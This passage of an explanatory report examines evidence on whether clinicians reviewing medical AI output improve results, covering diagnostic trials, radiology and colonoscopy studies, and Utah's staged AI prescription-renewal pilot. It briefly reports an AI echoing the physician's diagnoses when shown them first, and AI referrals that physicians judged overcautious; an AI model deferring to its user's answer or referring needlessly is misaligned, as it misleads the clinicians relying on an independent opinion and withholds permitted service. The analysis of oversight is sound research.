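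When a trial tests clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, subtracting the AI-alone result from the combined result gives the value of the review, and subtracting the clinician-alone result gives the value of the software. Many trials have no AI-alone arm, including SCREEN in Saudi Arabia, which compared visible alerts with silent ones. Hospitals have good reason not to let software treat patients unsupervised. Researchers can instead score the software's unreviewed answers without acting on them, but this shows only whether the answers were correct, not whether acting on them would have helped patients recover.

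### Why agreement does not show value

Edit rates and agreement rates have the same weakness as override rates. A reviewer who approves everything unread agrees with the software 100% of the time but adds nothing.

A trend in agreement is hard to interpret, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) shows. The study followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

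Radiologists may have disagreed with the software less often because they learned that it was usually right, which would be an improvement. They may also have become less careful. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and a busier reader has less time to check the software's findings. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, at least one of those groups must have been wrong fairly often, but we can't tell from the logs which.

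The study used later scans as a partial check. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the software's advice, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the software. Some of those first diagnoses were probably wrong, but in other cases the clot may have cleared by the second scan. Patients who need another scan within a month are also not typical. Mortality did not change over the study, which is reassuring, but mortality is too broad a measure to reveal a modest change in the quality of review.

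### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better on tasks that involve creating content and on tasks where people outperform the AI, according to MIT Sloan, where Malone works.

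This finding doesn't mean that human review usually makes results worse. If a doctor scores 90 alone, the software scores 70 and the two together score 85, the combination is worse than the doctor but 15 points better than unreviewed software. Review makes results worse only when the combination scores lower than the software alone, which is most likely when the software is better than the doctor.

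Recent diagnostic experiments may already be in that position. On one set of written cases, Goh and colleagues had found that a language model by itself did significantly better than physicians who used it. Some of the same researchers then tried to design a better way of working together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, randomised 70 US physicians to one of two workflows with a customised version of GPT-4:

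- **AI first:** the physician entered the case, read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote her own answer.
- **Clinician first:** the physician wrote an answer using conventional resources, gave it to the AI with the case, read the AI's response and then kept or revised her answer.

In both workflows, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases.

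| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The software clearly helped the physicians, but neither combined score differed significantly from the AI's own, so the physicians' involvement added no measurable benefit. The AI-alone score comes from only 30 answers, so their involvement could still have helped or hurt slightly.

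The overall difference between the two workflows could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI did well on these cases, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would have raised their scores. The result is therefore weak evidence against having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the software's, since deferring to software that is often wrong would lower their scores.

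The clinician-first workflow also had a flaw, because the AI received the physician's answer before giving its own and tended to repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's response 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined this effect in eight AI models and found that a clinician's reasoning sometimes improved the AI's advice and sometimes made it worse. A hospital could keep the two opinions independent by having the physician and the software each answer before either receives the other's response.

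In the clinician-first group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physician saw the AI's response and fell in 12.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compares physicians who diagnosed first with physicians who had AI help throughout. Five junior specialists diagnosed first, while the physicians who had AI help throughout included residents, so differences between the workflows could come from the physicians' experience as well as from the order of the steps.

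### The facts that vignettes supply

Critics of such experiments object that written cases favour the AI because somebody has already collected the relevant facts. Everett and colleagues concede this and add that language models may also have an advantage because they often learn from text that includes cases written in this style.

The AI-alone score of 87% therefore measures the AI together with the clinician who collected the facts. In a clinic, software can't use a fact if nobody has asked the patient about it.

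This objection weakens the case for letting software diagnose alone, but it doesn't show that reviewing its output works. A doctor who collects the facts herself contributes before the software gives advice. If she then approves its diagnosis without thinking, her approval adds nothing. The evidence from real patients is also mixed. At the Mount Sinai hospitals, adding triage nurses' own predictions did not improve the software's forecasts of who would be admitted, even though the nurses had seen the patients.

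A fairer AI-alone arm would have the software question patients itself, while a second clinician interviews the same patients independently. The comparison would then include errors caused by failing to ask the right question.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As software improves, review adds less because there are fewer errors to catch, as the worked example shows. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Psychologists have found that people searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which they call the prevalence effect.

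If the software was wrong 1% of the time and the doctor's catch rate fell from 30% to 20%, she would correct two errors per 1,000 drafts instead of three, and the net result would worsen from −6.9 to −7.9.

She would probably also make fewer needless changes as she came to trust the software. If her wrong-correction rate fell to 0.2%, she would correct two errors and introduce two, leaving the total unchanged. A complacent reviewer may therefore do less damage than a diligent one who makes more needless changes, but the hospital still pays for her time and tells patients that a doctor checked the work.

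### Whether doctors lose the skill they need for review

A reviewer can't correct an error she no longer has the skill to recognise. The best-known evidence that AI might weaken this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. The tool was on some days and off others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done with the tool off in the three months after.

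Before doctors had the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients. Once they had it, the rate fell to 22.4% when they worked without it (95% confidence interval for the difference 1.6 to 10.5 points), and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. When they used the tool, the rate was 25.3%, so they may have done no better with AI than they had before they used it.

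All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London doubts that such doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. He adds that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed.

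Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The numbers of advanced adenomas and cancers hardly changed, though the study was too small to support firm conclusions about either.

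In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors may shift their attention, for example from scanning each frame to exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

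A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. It followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched examinations. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, doctors who already detected many adenomas improved even in examinations without AI, and the others stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the AI system. None of the doctors were beginners, who might never acquire the skill if they learned with AI from the start.

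Deskilling is therefore plausible but unproven. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and track performance with and without it separately. This would keep doctors practiced at working unaided and give hospitals a current figure for clinicians alone to compare with the other two.

### Utah's plan to reduce review in stages

If review adds little once software has proved reliable, a regulator could require review at first and later drop the requirement. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In January 2026, the state waived some of its rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI questions patients and decides whether to renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI can't prescribe a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances.

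The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

1. A physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI issues the renewal, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The AI issues renewals, and clinicians review a random sample.

Sources differ on how long the phases last. According to Healthesystems, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also gives 250 per class, citing Politico.

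The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI in the pilot. Doctronic must also report complaints, any harm it learns of and its results against benchmarks for each phase. The agreement becomes void if Doctronic fails to meet an obligation and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the problem. Either side can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

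These rules give officials wide discretion. Their letter requires "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second can begin, but it doesn't specify what error rate would meet that standard or what would force a return to full review.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, after five months, the pilot's AI had recommended renewing prescriptions in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risk.

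Agreement between reviewers is a sensible benchmark, because software can't match every physician when physicians disagree. But the reviewers judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a woman about a new cough, two physicians reading her file could agree with each other and with the AI while all three missed a side effect of her blood pressure drug. To find such omissions, the state would need clinicians to interview a sample of patients or check those patients' existing medical records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered requiring access to those records, and the state's slides list stronger record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

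The first phase is also too short to rule out rare but serious errors. If 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 renewals without one, it could still be about 0.24%, or one in 400. Random sampling would then find problems slowly. If one renewal in 500 were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would find only one of the 10 or so errors the AI made in every 5,000 renewals.

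The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. The board asked officials in April to suspend the pilot, but they refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason depends on how often physicians catch the system's errors, which the figures on how often they agree with it do not measure. Adding a few deliberate errors in the first phase, such as a file with a hidden drug interaction, would show whether the physicians noticed them. Nobody would be at risk if the system blocked those renewals from reaching a pharmacy.

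Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review becomes occasional in such pilots. Occasional review may be enough if serious errors are very rare and the software stays the same, but Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without the same scrutiny. A firmer rule would return the software to full review after any major update, or whenever serious errors in the random sample exceeded a preset limit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 the state's pilots also included products from Legion, Nolla and August AI. Each would need its own test, because Doctronic's results don't show how often another company's software is wrong.
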